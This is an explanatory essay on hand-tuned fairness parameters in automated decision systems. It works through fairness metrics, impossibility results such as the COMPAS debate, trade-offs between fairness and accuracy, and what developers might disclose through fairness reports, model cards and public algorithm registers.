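# Should developers of automated decision systems disclose how they tuned them for fairness?

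## What is a hand-tuned fairness parameter?

A decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation determines or influences a decision about a person. Employers use them to sort job applications, banks use them to estimate who will repay a loan, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and clinics to predict which patients will drop out of treatment. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. A decision about work, credit, housing, education, health care, benefits or liberty is a consequential decision.

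Decision systems often produce different results for different groups, such as men and women, or Black and white applicants. Developers who try to narrow these differences must decide how far to go. A hand-tuned fairness parameter is a number or rule that people, not the training process, set to change how results differ between groups. It might be a minimum ratio between two groups' admission rates, a weight on fairness in the formula that guides training, or a lower cut-off for one group. Such settings express values, which *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes as "often hidden in the technicalities of the implementation".

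### From a record to a decision

Many decision systems work in two steps. First, a model turns what the deployer knows about a person into a score, often a probability, such as an 83% chance that a borrower will repay. Then a decision rule turns the score into an outcome. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends to everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 80%. A computer trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the recorded outcomes of many past cases as closely as possible, but a person chooses the 80% cutoff.

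An invented job-training programme receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. It has room for everyone but wants to admit only people who will finish. Its model sorts applicants into three bands, whose members finish at rates of 90%, 60% and 30%. The bands contain 500, 300 and 200 people from group A, and 200, 300 and 500 from group B. The programme admits anyone who is more likely than not to finish, so it takes the top two bands, which hold 800 people from group A and 500 from group B.

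The rule does not use group membership, and the percentages are accurate for both groups. No other rule that uses only these bands would get more decisions right. The gap of 30 percentage points comes entirely from how the two groups are distributed across the bands. The model does not include the reasons for that distribution, which could be schooling, money or earlier discrimination.

### What to equalise

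A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's results or errors between groups. The simplest one compares selection rates, where a group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Here the rate is 80% for A and 50% for B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so B's is 0.625. A ratio of 1 means the two groups are selected at the same rate, which computer scientists usually call demographic or statistical parity.

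Few rules require a ratio of 1. Under the four-fifths rule, the familiar benchmark in US employment law, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the underlying guidelines, though according to the National Law Review the change would not affect how other agencies apply them. A developer who adopts 0.8 as a target turns the benchmark into a tolerance, the largest gap between groups that the developer will accept.

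New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish selection rates and impact ratios. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, whose ratio against white men, the group with the highest selection rate, is 0.789. Selecting one more of these women would have raised that ratio to 0.90. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

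Selection rates also leave out whether the system picked the right people. The true positive rate does not: it is the share of people with the good outcome who receive the favourable decision. Of the 690 people in A who would finish the course, the programme admits 630, or 91.3%. Of the 510 in B who would finish, it admits 360, or 70.6%. (A real programme never observes how a rejected applicant would have done, so its developer has to estimate these figures.)

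In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call equal true positive rates "equal opportunity". They proposed it because they saw two problems with equal selection. First, a lender can satisfy equal selection by approving qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Second, when two groups repay at different rates, equal selection rules out even a perfect predictor, which would approve them at different rates, whereas equal opportunity allows it. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that people with the bad outcome are equally likely to receive the favourable decision whichever group they are in.

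A score is calibrated when it matches the actual success rate in every group. For example, 60% of the people with a score of 60% finish, whether they belong to A or B. The programme's score is calibrated by construction. Predictive parity applies to decisions rather than scores, and it holds when the people selected from each group succeed at the same rate. The programme's decisions do not meet this condition, even though its score is calibrated, because 78.8% of the people it admits from A finish, compared with 72.0% of those from B.

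### Why the metrics conflict

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS had predictive parity, meaning that defendants labeled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found both descriptions accurate and proved that the gap in false positive rates followed from predictive parity.

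The proof rests on one identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. PPV is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get the label, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who do not. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, each group's FPR is proportional to p/(1 − p). In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. A tool with equal PPV and FNR for both groups would therefore have an FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The conflict arises only if the base rates differ and some people with the high-risk label do not reoffend.

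Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores without a cut-off. They considered calibration within each group and two balance conditions, which require the groups to have the same average score among people who turn out to have the outcome, and the same average score among people who don't. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. They also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a human judge's. It assumes the scorer already knows the true rate of the outcome for every type of person, so a larger sample with the same information about each person would not help.

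The training programme meets the theorem's conditions, since its base rates differ (69% in A and 51% in B), its predictions are imperfect and its score is calibrated. The groups' average scores therefore have to differ. Among people who would finish, the average is 0.77 in A and 0.62 in B, and among people who would not, it is 0.51 in A and 0.40 in B. The developer could raise B's scores until one of these pairs matched, but then an applicant from B with a score of 60% would be less likely to finish than an applicant from A with the same score.

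This is why an engineer cannot simply carry out the instruction "make it fair". When base rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect, somebody has to decide which kind of equality to give up. The data cannot settle that choice, because it depends on whether it is worse to turn away a person who would have finished or to admit a person who will not. Hertweck and colleagues break the decision into six questions. One concerns what the decision maker gains. Four concern what fairness means in the particular case: what counts as a benefit to the people affected, which groups matter, who has a claim to equal consideration, and whether the goal is equality or something else, such as the best result for the worst-off. The sixth is how strongly to pursue fairness when it conflicts with the decision maker's own goal.

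### Where developers intervene

Choosing a fairness metric does not determine the method for meeting it. *A Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence Fairness Reporting* (Yap and Lim, 2022) lists the metric and the method as separate items for a company to report. Developers can adjust the training data (pre-processing), the training objective (in-processing) or the model's output scores (post-processing).

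A common way to adjust the data is reweighing, which makes some past cases count more than others. In *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, a case's weight is the frequency its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by that combination's actual frequency in the data. Suppose the programme's past records look like its current applicants. Half the people belong to B and 60% of everyone finishes, so finishers from B would make up 30% of the records if group and outcome were unrelated. They actually make up 25.5%, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.255, or 1.18. A finisher from A gets 0.87. In the weighted data, 60% of each group finishes, so there is no overall link between group and finishing for the model to learn. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, points out that reweighing leaves every recorded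 outcome unchanged. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tests the method on models that predict whether patients will stay on medication for opioid addiction.

To act on the objective, a developer adds a fairness penalty. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest error. Training with a penalty looks for the model with the smallest value of

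error + λ × gap

where the gap is the difference between groups on the chosen metric and λ is a number that the developer types in. It works as an exchange rate. With λ at 0 the gap has no influence. With λ at 0.2, a model that closes the gap by five percentage points comes out ahead as long as its error rises by less than one point.

The last option changes how the model's scores are used, by moving a cut-off or reordering a ranking, without changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equal opportunity by giving each group its own cut-off. Equalized odds can also require randomizing the outcome for people whose scores fall in a certain range.

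Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that models trained on pre-processed data still showed substantial unfairness. They noted that post-processing has provable guarantees, but it may miss the most accurate fair model, and the deployer has to know each person's group when making a decision. Developers nonetheless favour pre-processing. In the GitHub projects that *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined, 37.9% used pre-processing and 17.2% used post-processing. The credit-approval projects used all three types between them, so in lending, at least, a list of fairness settings could have several entries.

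### One setting, turned up by degrees

Suppose the managers of the training programme find B's selection rate too low. They keep the model and still admit the top two bands, but they also hold a lottery to admit a share s of the 500 people in B's lowest band. That share is about the simplest kind of hand-tuned fairness parameter. Changing s does not affect group A, whose selection rate stays at 80% and true positive rate at 91.3%, with 78.8% of those admitted finishing.

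| Share s of B's lowest band admitted | B's selection rate | Impact ratio | B's true positive rate | Admitted B applicants who finish | Correct decisions, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.625 | 70.6% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| 28% | 64% | 0.80 | 78.8% | 62.8% | 71.2% |
| 60% | 80% | 1.00 | 88.2% | 56.3% | 68.0% |
| 70.4% | 85.2% | 0.94 (for A) | 91.3% | 54.6% | 67.0% |

In the 28% row, the lottery admits 140 people, of whom 42 (30%) will finish and 98 will not. B now has 640 of its 1,000 people admitted, or 64%, and 64% divided by A's 80% is 0.8. Before the lottery, the programme made 1,480 correct decisions out of 2,000: it admitted 990 people who would finish and turned away 490 who would not. The lottery adds 42 correct admissions and reverses 98 correct rejections, which leaves 1,424 correct decisions, or 71.2%.

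Meeting the four-fifths benchmark requires a 28% lottery, equal selection requires 60%, and equal opportunity requires 70.4%. At 70.4%, where true positive rates are equal, B's selection rate is higher than A's. Each increase moves the system further from predictive parity and lowers its accuracy, though accuracy need not fall in every system.

At 28%, the clearest winners are the 42 people who finish a course that the original rule would have denied them. The 98 who drop out got a chance and may also have lost some months and some money, so whether they are better off depends on what a failed attempt costs. The programme pays for 98 unfinished courses. Another 360 people in B's lowest band lose the draw, and about 108 of them would have finished. Nobody in A loses a place, because the programme has room; with a fixed number of places, every lottery winner would displace someone with better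 odds. But the 200 people in A's lowest band have exactly the same score as the people in the lottery and no chance of getting in. (Whether a group-specific rule like this is lawful is a separate matter.)

A fairness metric does not show any of this. The managers could also have equalized selection rates by turning away the 300 people in A's middle band. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 50%, and 71.0% of decisions would be correct, three percentage points more than with the lottery, which also equalizes the rates. But turning those people away would take places from 180 who would have finished, without giving any to people in B.

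Real data produce the same kind of choice. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built a family of models from the records of Black and white defendants and plotted a trade-off curve showing the best accuracy they found at each level of a fairness metric. They measured disparity as the gap between the groups in the number of false positives or of false negatives, whichever gap was larger. Reducing it from 158 to 21 raised the total number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651, about three extra errors for each unit of disparity removed. Participants who saw such trade-offs chose very different models. The curve rules out models that are worse on both counts, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining models to another.

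### Set by hand or learned

Training produces most of the numbers in a model. In the programme, the computer estimated the 90%, 60% and 30% from past records. The managers chose s themselves, for its effect on the two groups.

Whether a parameter counts as a fairness parameter depends partly on why it was set. The programme's original cut-off also affects the gap, since the gap would vanish if everyone got in. But the managers set it at 50% to get the most decisions right, so it is not a fairness parameter. It would be one if they had lowered it for all applicants to help B. The same number could be chosen for either reason, so an outsider who sees only the number cannot tell whether it is a fairness parameter.

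Automation makes it even harder to say whether a parameter is hand-tuned. A developer might train a hundred models, each with a different λ, and have software keep the most accurate one whose impact ratio is at least 0.8, so no person picks the final λ. Agarwal and colleagues build the search into training. People set the largest gap c that they will accept. The algorithm raises λ while the model's gap is larger than c and lowers it when the gap is smaller, until the model and λ settle.

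In the lottery example, each additional percentage point of B's lowest band that the lottery admits lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and narrows the gap between the two selection rates by 0.5 points. Narrowing the gap by one point therefore lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. If the managers will accept a gap of 16 points, the algorithm returns s = 28% and λ = 0.2. If they will accept only 10 points, it returns s = 40%, but λ is still 0.2. Since λ is the same for every tolerance between 0 and 30 points, someone who knew it could not tell how much equality the managers wanted. Setting λ by hand would be no more transparent here, because a value of 0.19 produces no lottery and 0.21 produces the full 60%.

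*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a similar case at the data stage. An evolutionary search finds the weights on the training data, but people choose the fairness objective it uses. According to the paper's subtitle, how well this works depends on that objective.

In all these cases, the hand-tuned parameter is the entry a person would have to change to alter the gap between groups. It is 0.8 for the hundred models and c for the method of Agarwal and colleagues. The entry can have more than one part. Agarwal and colleagues add a small allowance for sampling error to c, because a sample never matches the population exactly, and the algorithm enforces the sum as its tolerance.

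## Does favouring fairness always cost accuracy?

A developer who reports having given up accuracy for fairness assumes that favouring fairness reduced accuracy. It did in the training programme, where the 28% lottery raised the impact ratio to 0.8 and lowered the share of correct decisions from 74.0% to 71.2%. But that loss depends on what the managers compare the lottery with, and under some comparisons the same selection rates come with a gain in accuracy.

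### The case for an unavoidable cost

Imagine that a developer could list every possible model and pick the most accurate. Now strike out the models whose gap between groups is too large, and pick again. The second winner was on the first list too, so it cannot beat the first winner. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, writes this as an inequality. If C is the set of models that meet the constraint and H is the set of all models, then

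lowest error in C ≥ lowest error in H

The two sides are equal if one of the most accurate models happens to meet the constraint.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, applied this to courts that decide whom to detain before trial. They assume that a court weighs the violent crime it prevents against the number of people it detains. The best rule on that measure is to detain everyone above a single level of risk, whatever their race. Equalising detention rates or false positive rates generally requires a different cut-off for each race, so the court detains some people who pose less risk than others it releases.

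"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" used the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County to estimate how fairness rules would affect violent crime. Every rule it compared detained 30% of defendants. Compared with using the same risk cut-off for everyone, detaining Black and white defendants at equal rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%. Equal false positive rates raised it by an estimated 7%, and equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions raised it by an estimated 4%. However, the single cut-off detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of those who were Black and 14% of those who were white.

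### Better information

These estimates hold the risk scores fixed. Suppose instead that the training programme drops the lottery and buys a better entrance test. In B's lowest band, the test identifies 140 people who finish at a rate of 60%. The other 360 finish at about 18%, since the band still averages 30%. Admitting the 140 gives B a selection rate of 64%, the same as with the lottery. But 84 of them finish and 56 do not, so the programme makes 28 more correct decisions than it did originally, and accuracy rises from 74.0% to 75.4%.

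The inequality still holds, because the test has enlarged the set of possible models and the benchmark for accuracy is now 75.4%. To go further and equalise selection rates, the programme would have to admit 160 of the remaining 360, which would lower accuracy to 70.3%. If the programme also gave the test to group A, and found the same proportion of promising people in A's lowest band, A's selection rate would rise to 85.6% and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.75.

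In theory, the programme could select both groups at equal rates with an accuracy of up to 91%, compared with 74% now. A perfect test would select 69% of A and 51% of B, and equalising those rates takes 180 wrong decisions out of 2,000. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) proved a general version of this result. They conclude that a firm cannot defend a gap just by pointing to different base rates, unless its model is already extremely accurate. They also warn that there may be many combinations of accuracy and selection rates that no reasonable model can achieve, since the calculation assumes knowledge of everyone's outcome.

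American property taxes show that better information can improve both accuracy and fairness. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth, and the estimate determines the tax. Sparse data pull the estimates towards the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, used data on 26 million sales to test whether more information would help. In each of 2,059 counties, they trained one model on three characteristics of a property and another on all the characteristics available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added neighbourhood census data to models built on counties' existing assessments. This made a significant difference in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both measures improved in 229 of those,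 while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness even here. For one pair of measures, Smith and colleagues show that if two models have the same average prediction, the more accurate one is less fair only when the variance of its estimates falls by more than its squared error does. Appeals can also make a tax roll more accurate but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by sale price appealed four times as often as owners in the bottom fifth. Appeals therefore mostly correct the over-assessment of expensive homes, which can shift more of the tax burden onto cheap ones.

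The result does not apply directly to hiring or lending. In the property-tax study, a perfect predictor is perfectly fair, but if fairness means selecting the same share of each group, a perfect predictor is fair only when the groups have equal base rates. The study also starts from assessments with much room for improvement, and Smith and colleagues caution that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already do well.

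### Separate cut-offs in four public programmes

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) reports a more direct test, which imposed a fairness rule without adding any data. The test covered four problems where an agency can help only so many people or places. One was mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas. The others were housing inspections in San Jose, support for the 10,000 students in San Salvador most likely to drop out of school, and help for 1,000 school projects on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose.

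They measured accuracy as the share of those selected who turned out to have the need. For fairness, they compared true positive rates between groups and gave each group its own cut-off to equalise them. They set the cut-offs on one period's data and checked the results on a later period's. Without the adjustment, the disparities ranged from 50% in the jail data to 250% in the student data. The adjustment reduced them substantially, yet accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

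Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that swapping some people for others loses little when help is scarce, because the cut-off is high and there is plenty of need both just above and just below it. The training programme's lottery loses a lot because it extends from people with a 60% chance of finishing down to people with a 30% chance. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where a programme serves more of the population, or where the data predict much less well for one group.

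Part of the contrast with the bail estimates may also come from the units. The lottery lowers the training programme's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and raises the number of admitted people who drop out by 32%, from 310 to 408. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the effect seem much larger.

Tests from 2025 mostly support the idea that the first steps towards fairness reduce accuracy very little. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) varied λ, the weight on fairness during training, on four standard data sets. Accuracy stayed fairly stable at small and moderate values of λ and dropped visibly at high ones. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) compared models with and without fairness constraints on five data sets, found differences in accuracy of at most 0.06, and counted this as no substantial loss. That is a generous reading, because a loss of six percentage points means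 120 more wrong decisions among 2,000 applicants, and is as much as the training programme loses by using the lottery to reach full equality of selection rates.

### Equally accurate models

For most prediction problems, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individual people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity, and Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that it is almost always present. If the disagreements fall unevenly across groups, models with the same accuracy have different gaps between groups. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) looked for the largest and smallest gaps among models that performed about as well as COMPAS. Models at both extremes had test errors comparable to COMPAS's, and sometimes lower.

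Chance alone can produce such differences. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, repeating the same procedures with different random choices. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the smallest gap lowered accuracy by about 5%. However, the researchers trained each model on only 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, and the researchers expect larger samples to reduce the variation.

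A developer who trained one model, added a fairness penalty and saw accuracy fall has measured the loss only against that one model. Another training run might have narrowed the gap between groups just as much with no loss of accuracy.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Under US disparate impact law, a firm can be liable for a practice that harms one group more than another, even a practice with a business justification, if a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. For a decision system, that alternative is another model that works about as well with a smaller gap between groups. The simplest way to look for one is to retrain many times and keep the model with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough.

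Such a search could go on forever, so Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. The developer first decides how much a given reduction in the gap is worth compared with the cost of training another model. The search ends when the results so far show, with high probability, that the expected benefit of one more model does not justify its cost. In their experiments, after about 60 models, each extra one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The value the developer puts on a smaller gap is a hand-tuned fairness parameter that the developer could easily leave out of a disclosure.

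A bigger problem is that fairness gains may vanish on new data. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women in Boston mortgage decisions, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20.08%. On its best split the gap was 6.74%, the smallest of the four, so a developer who reported only that split could present the least fair type on average as the fairest. In a second experiment, they trained a model on one part of Boston and applied it to another. The gap grew from 8.69% to 30.63% while accuracy rose from 82% to 92%, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

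Laufer and colleagues guarded against this by choosing models on one set of data and testing them on another. On census data about income, searching through up to 100 models narrowed the gap for every type of model they tried. Their measure of predictive performance improved for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and worsened for logistic regression. On a small German credit data set, the search produced no reliable reduction in the gap. For random forests on the census data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data in only 30% to 37% of searches, so an honest developer's files will often contain a rejected model that later turns out to be fairer.

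There is no agreed definition of an alternative either. Laufer and colleagues ask for a model that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, require that neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate rise, because a lender's profit depends on both. The training programme's new test is more accurate and meets the first standard, but it fails the second because the false positive rate, the share of non-finishers who get in, rises from 38.8% to 45.8%. There is also no agreement on how much accuracy an alternative may lose, and the lender Upstart and its outside monitor could not settle the question.

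The method of Gillis and colleagues can prove that no alternative exists, but only among linear models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test that assumes there is no alternative and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. If they do not, the sample may be too small to reveal one. Outsiders face a more basic obstacle, which is access. To find the alternative, a plaintiff would need the defendant's training data and exact set-up, as a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out.

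### Accurate about what?

Developers measure accuracy against labels, or recorded outcomes, which may be a poor stand-in for what the decision maker wants to know. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, gives the example of a hiring model that predicts how similar an applicant is to current employees, when the employer wants to know who will do the job well. In the Broward County study, the label was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate that group's risk, and probably also the loss from equalising detention rates.

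Biased labels can make a fairness adjustment appear to lower accuracy when it actually raises it. Suppose the training programme's records miss many people from B who finished, and the true finishing rate in B's lowest band is 55% rather than the recorded 30%. The original lottery lowers accuracy from 74.0% to 71.2% when measured against the records, but raises it from 67.8% to 68.5% when measured against what happened, because 77 of the 140 lottery winners finish.

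Cofone concludes that there can be no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Fairness can still reduce accuracy in predicting a particular label, and developers may have good reason to care about that label, as a bank that wants its money back does about recorded repayments. A developer who claims the label is biased needs evidence, such as an independent check of the training programme's completion records.

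The labels of rejected applicants are missing altogether, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. It affects the 140 people whom the new test picks out: the training programme has never admitted anyone from their band, so the 60% is an estimate until some of them enrol. (The lottery, for all its cost, would have supplied this evidence.)

### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. The second is called levelling down, as when A's middle band is turned away to match B's selection rate. A milder version, turning away 175 of those 300 people, reaches an impact ratio of 0.8 with accuracy at 72.25%, compared with 71.2% under the lottery. Software set to reach 0.8 with the smallest loss of accuracy would therefore level down.

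Fairness metrics based on error rates can also reduce accuracy. Equalized odds and similar metrics require equal error rates, which a developer can produce by making more mistakes about the group that the system serves better. Smith and colleagues note that this is the only way left when a model cannot become more accurate for the worst-off group. Cofone argues that these metrics cannot conflict with accuracy because they require the system to be accurate for every group, but a system can meet them with error rates that are equally high. The 7% rise in violent crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated came from equalising an error rate.

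Not every loss to the better-off group is levelling down. Rodolfa and colleagues kept the number of people selected fixed, so a place that one group lost went to the other. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* counts a new model as an alternative only if it is at least as accurate for each group separately, which excludes levelling down in the training programme.

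### Stating the cost truthfully

The managers of the training programme could truthfully report either that raising B's selection rate to 64% lowered accuracy by 2.8 points or that it raised it by 1.4 points. To make sense of either number, a reader needs to know the baseline, which other models the developer tried, what counted as a correct decision, which people the developer tested the system on, and how uncertain the result is.

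The managers might write that accuracy, measured against completion records, rose from 74.0% when admitting the top two bands to 75.4% with the new entrance test. They would add that they had also tried a lottery, which scored 71.2%, and that they had developed the test without using data from any of the 2,000 applicants in the comparison. Even if the programme knew how all 2,000 would have fared, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 0.2 to 2.6 points. If the managers had tried twenty tests and reported the best, that interval would be too optimistic unless they checked that test on new applicants. They should also give the results for A and B separately, because a single accuracy figure and a single ratio would not show whether B had gained places or A had lost them.

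## What would a disclosure contain, and where could it be published?

A disclosure could be one sentence on an application form or a folder containing all the code and data. Between those extremes are several pieces of information that a developer can publish separately. In rough order, from least to most revealing, they are:

1. That people adjusted the system for fairness. An applicant learns that group membership may have affected the decision, but not how.
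2. The fairness metric and the reason for choosing it. A reader can object that the developer equalised the wrong thing, such as selection rates instead of true positive rates.
3. The target and the tolerance. A reader can compare them with later results.
4. The method. A lottery for group B and turning away people in group A can produce the same impact ratio.
5. The measured effect on each group and on accuracy. A reader can see who gained, who lost and how many more mistakes the system makes.
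6. The options that the developer rejected. Without them, nobody can tell whether another option would have cost less.
7. Who decided. A default that an engineer left in place is different from a policy that a board approved.
8. The exact parameter value. An expert can use it to reproduce the setting.
9. The code and data. An outsider can use them to test most of the other statements.

The order is only rough, because some items can be worked out from others. Suppose the training programme announces that 500 people from B were in the lowest band, and that its lottery raised B's admissions from 500 to 640. Anyone can then work out that the lottery admitted 140 of the 500 people in that band, or 28%, so keeping that percentage secret would achieve nothing. But with a fairness penalty, the value of λ can reveal less than the tolerance, because the same λ can fit many tolerances.

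Someone who disagrees with the choice will often find the reasons and the rejected options more useful than the code. The programme's code would show that it admits 28% of B's lowest band, but not why the managers stopped at the four-fifths benchmark.

### A fairness report for companies

Yap and Lim proposed in 2022 that companies publish AI fairness reports, much as many already publish sustainability reports. Under this comply-or-explain scheme, a company would either provide the information or explain publicly why it had not, and investors, customers and the public would judge the explanation. They thought existing reports were far too thin. Microsoft's annual report for 2021 contained fewer than ten sentences on the risks of AI in more than 100 pages.

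A fairness report would have four parts. The first would list every use of machine learning, but give full detail only for systems that make predictions about individuals. Other uses belong on the list because they can be unfair too. For example, a smartphone app that detected potholes in Boston found more of them in wealthier neighbourhoods, where more people used smartphones.

The next part covers which fairness metrics the company used, why it chose them over others, how it handled the trade-offs, and how accurate the system is for each group. The developer of a screening test for diabetes, for example, might explain that it equalised false negative rates but not false positive rates, because a missed case does more harm than a repeated test. The disclosure then describes the debiasing methods the company used to meet its metrics. The last part covers the training data. A company that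 keeps its data private would have to commission an independent audit of the data and publish the auditor's report.

Yap and Lim want companies to report the method together with the metric because a good result on a metric can mislead. For instance, some techniques for removing gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, greatly reduced the measured bias. But researchers showed that the techniques had mostly hidden the bias and that other tests could still detect it.

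Yap and Lim argue that trade secrecy is no excuse for leaving out debiasing methods, because companies can report them "with little to no revelation about the AI model itself". This is convincing for the name of a method, since a competitor who reads "We reweighed the training records" learns nothing about which facts about applicants the model uses. The argument is weaker for exact settings. If the training programme published its reweighing weights, 1.18 for finishers from B and 0.87 for finishers from A, a competitor could work out that finishing was about 35% more common in A's records than in B's. Publishing a separate cut-off for each group would reveal even more, because the cut-offs are part of the decision rule.

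Yap and Lim test their scheme on the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs issued. The entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no violation of fair lending law, but found problems with transparency and communication. Yap and Lim think a fairness report could have reduced or prevented those problems.

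A report might have reassured the public, but it would not have answered Hansson's question, because results by group do not explain individual decisions. The regulator explained differences between spouses by their individual circumstances, such as only one spouse's name being on a mortgage. Yap and Lim also suggest a full list of the attributes in the credit model, which would come closer to answering his question.

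When one company builds a system and another organisation uses it, neither can write the whole disclosure alone. Police in Michigan wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match by face recognition software. The software came from Dataworks Plus and included components from two other companies. A developer can report how often its software makes false matches for each racial group, but only the police know how investigators use the list of possible matches it returns.

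### What existing templates cover

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended use, performance and limitations. The original 2019 template includes results for separate groups, as well as any decision threshold and the reason for choosing it. A fairness target would fit alongside these, but the template has no heading for one.

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposed a scorecard for audit results. (AI companies use "system card" to mean the safety reports they publish with new language models.) The scorecard has 56 criteria in a grid, with rows for data, model, code and system, and columns for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. A fairness adjustment would come under mitigation. But a scorecard mainly shows how well a system met the auditor's criteria, rather than the gap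 that the developer decided to accept.

Governments have gone further by setting up public registers where agencies describe the algorithms they use. Britain's register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government in 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that interact with the public directly. Under the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), agencies use the model performance field to report any fairness tests on subgroups and "any measures taken to address issues". This covers the results and, loosely, the adjustment, but not specifically the target.

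The guidance nonetheless includes a good example of a target. A fictional council uses a tool to allocate school places, and the tool must score above 0.85 on demographic parity for sex and religion. A lower score prompts the council to reconfigure the model, and a link leads to graphs of parity before and after the tool's introduction. In a few lines, the council has disclosed its metric, its tolerance, what happens when the tool misses it and the effect. It gives no reason for choosing 0.85, and does not reveal whether meeting it costs any family its preferred school. (The example predates version 4 of the template, released in May 2025 with revised prompts.)

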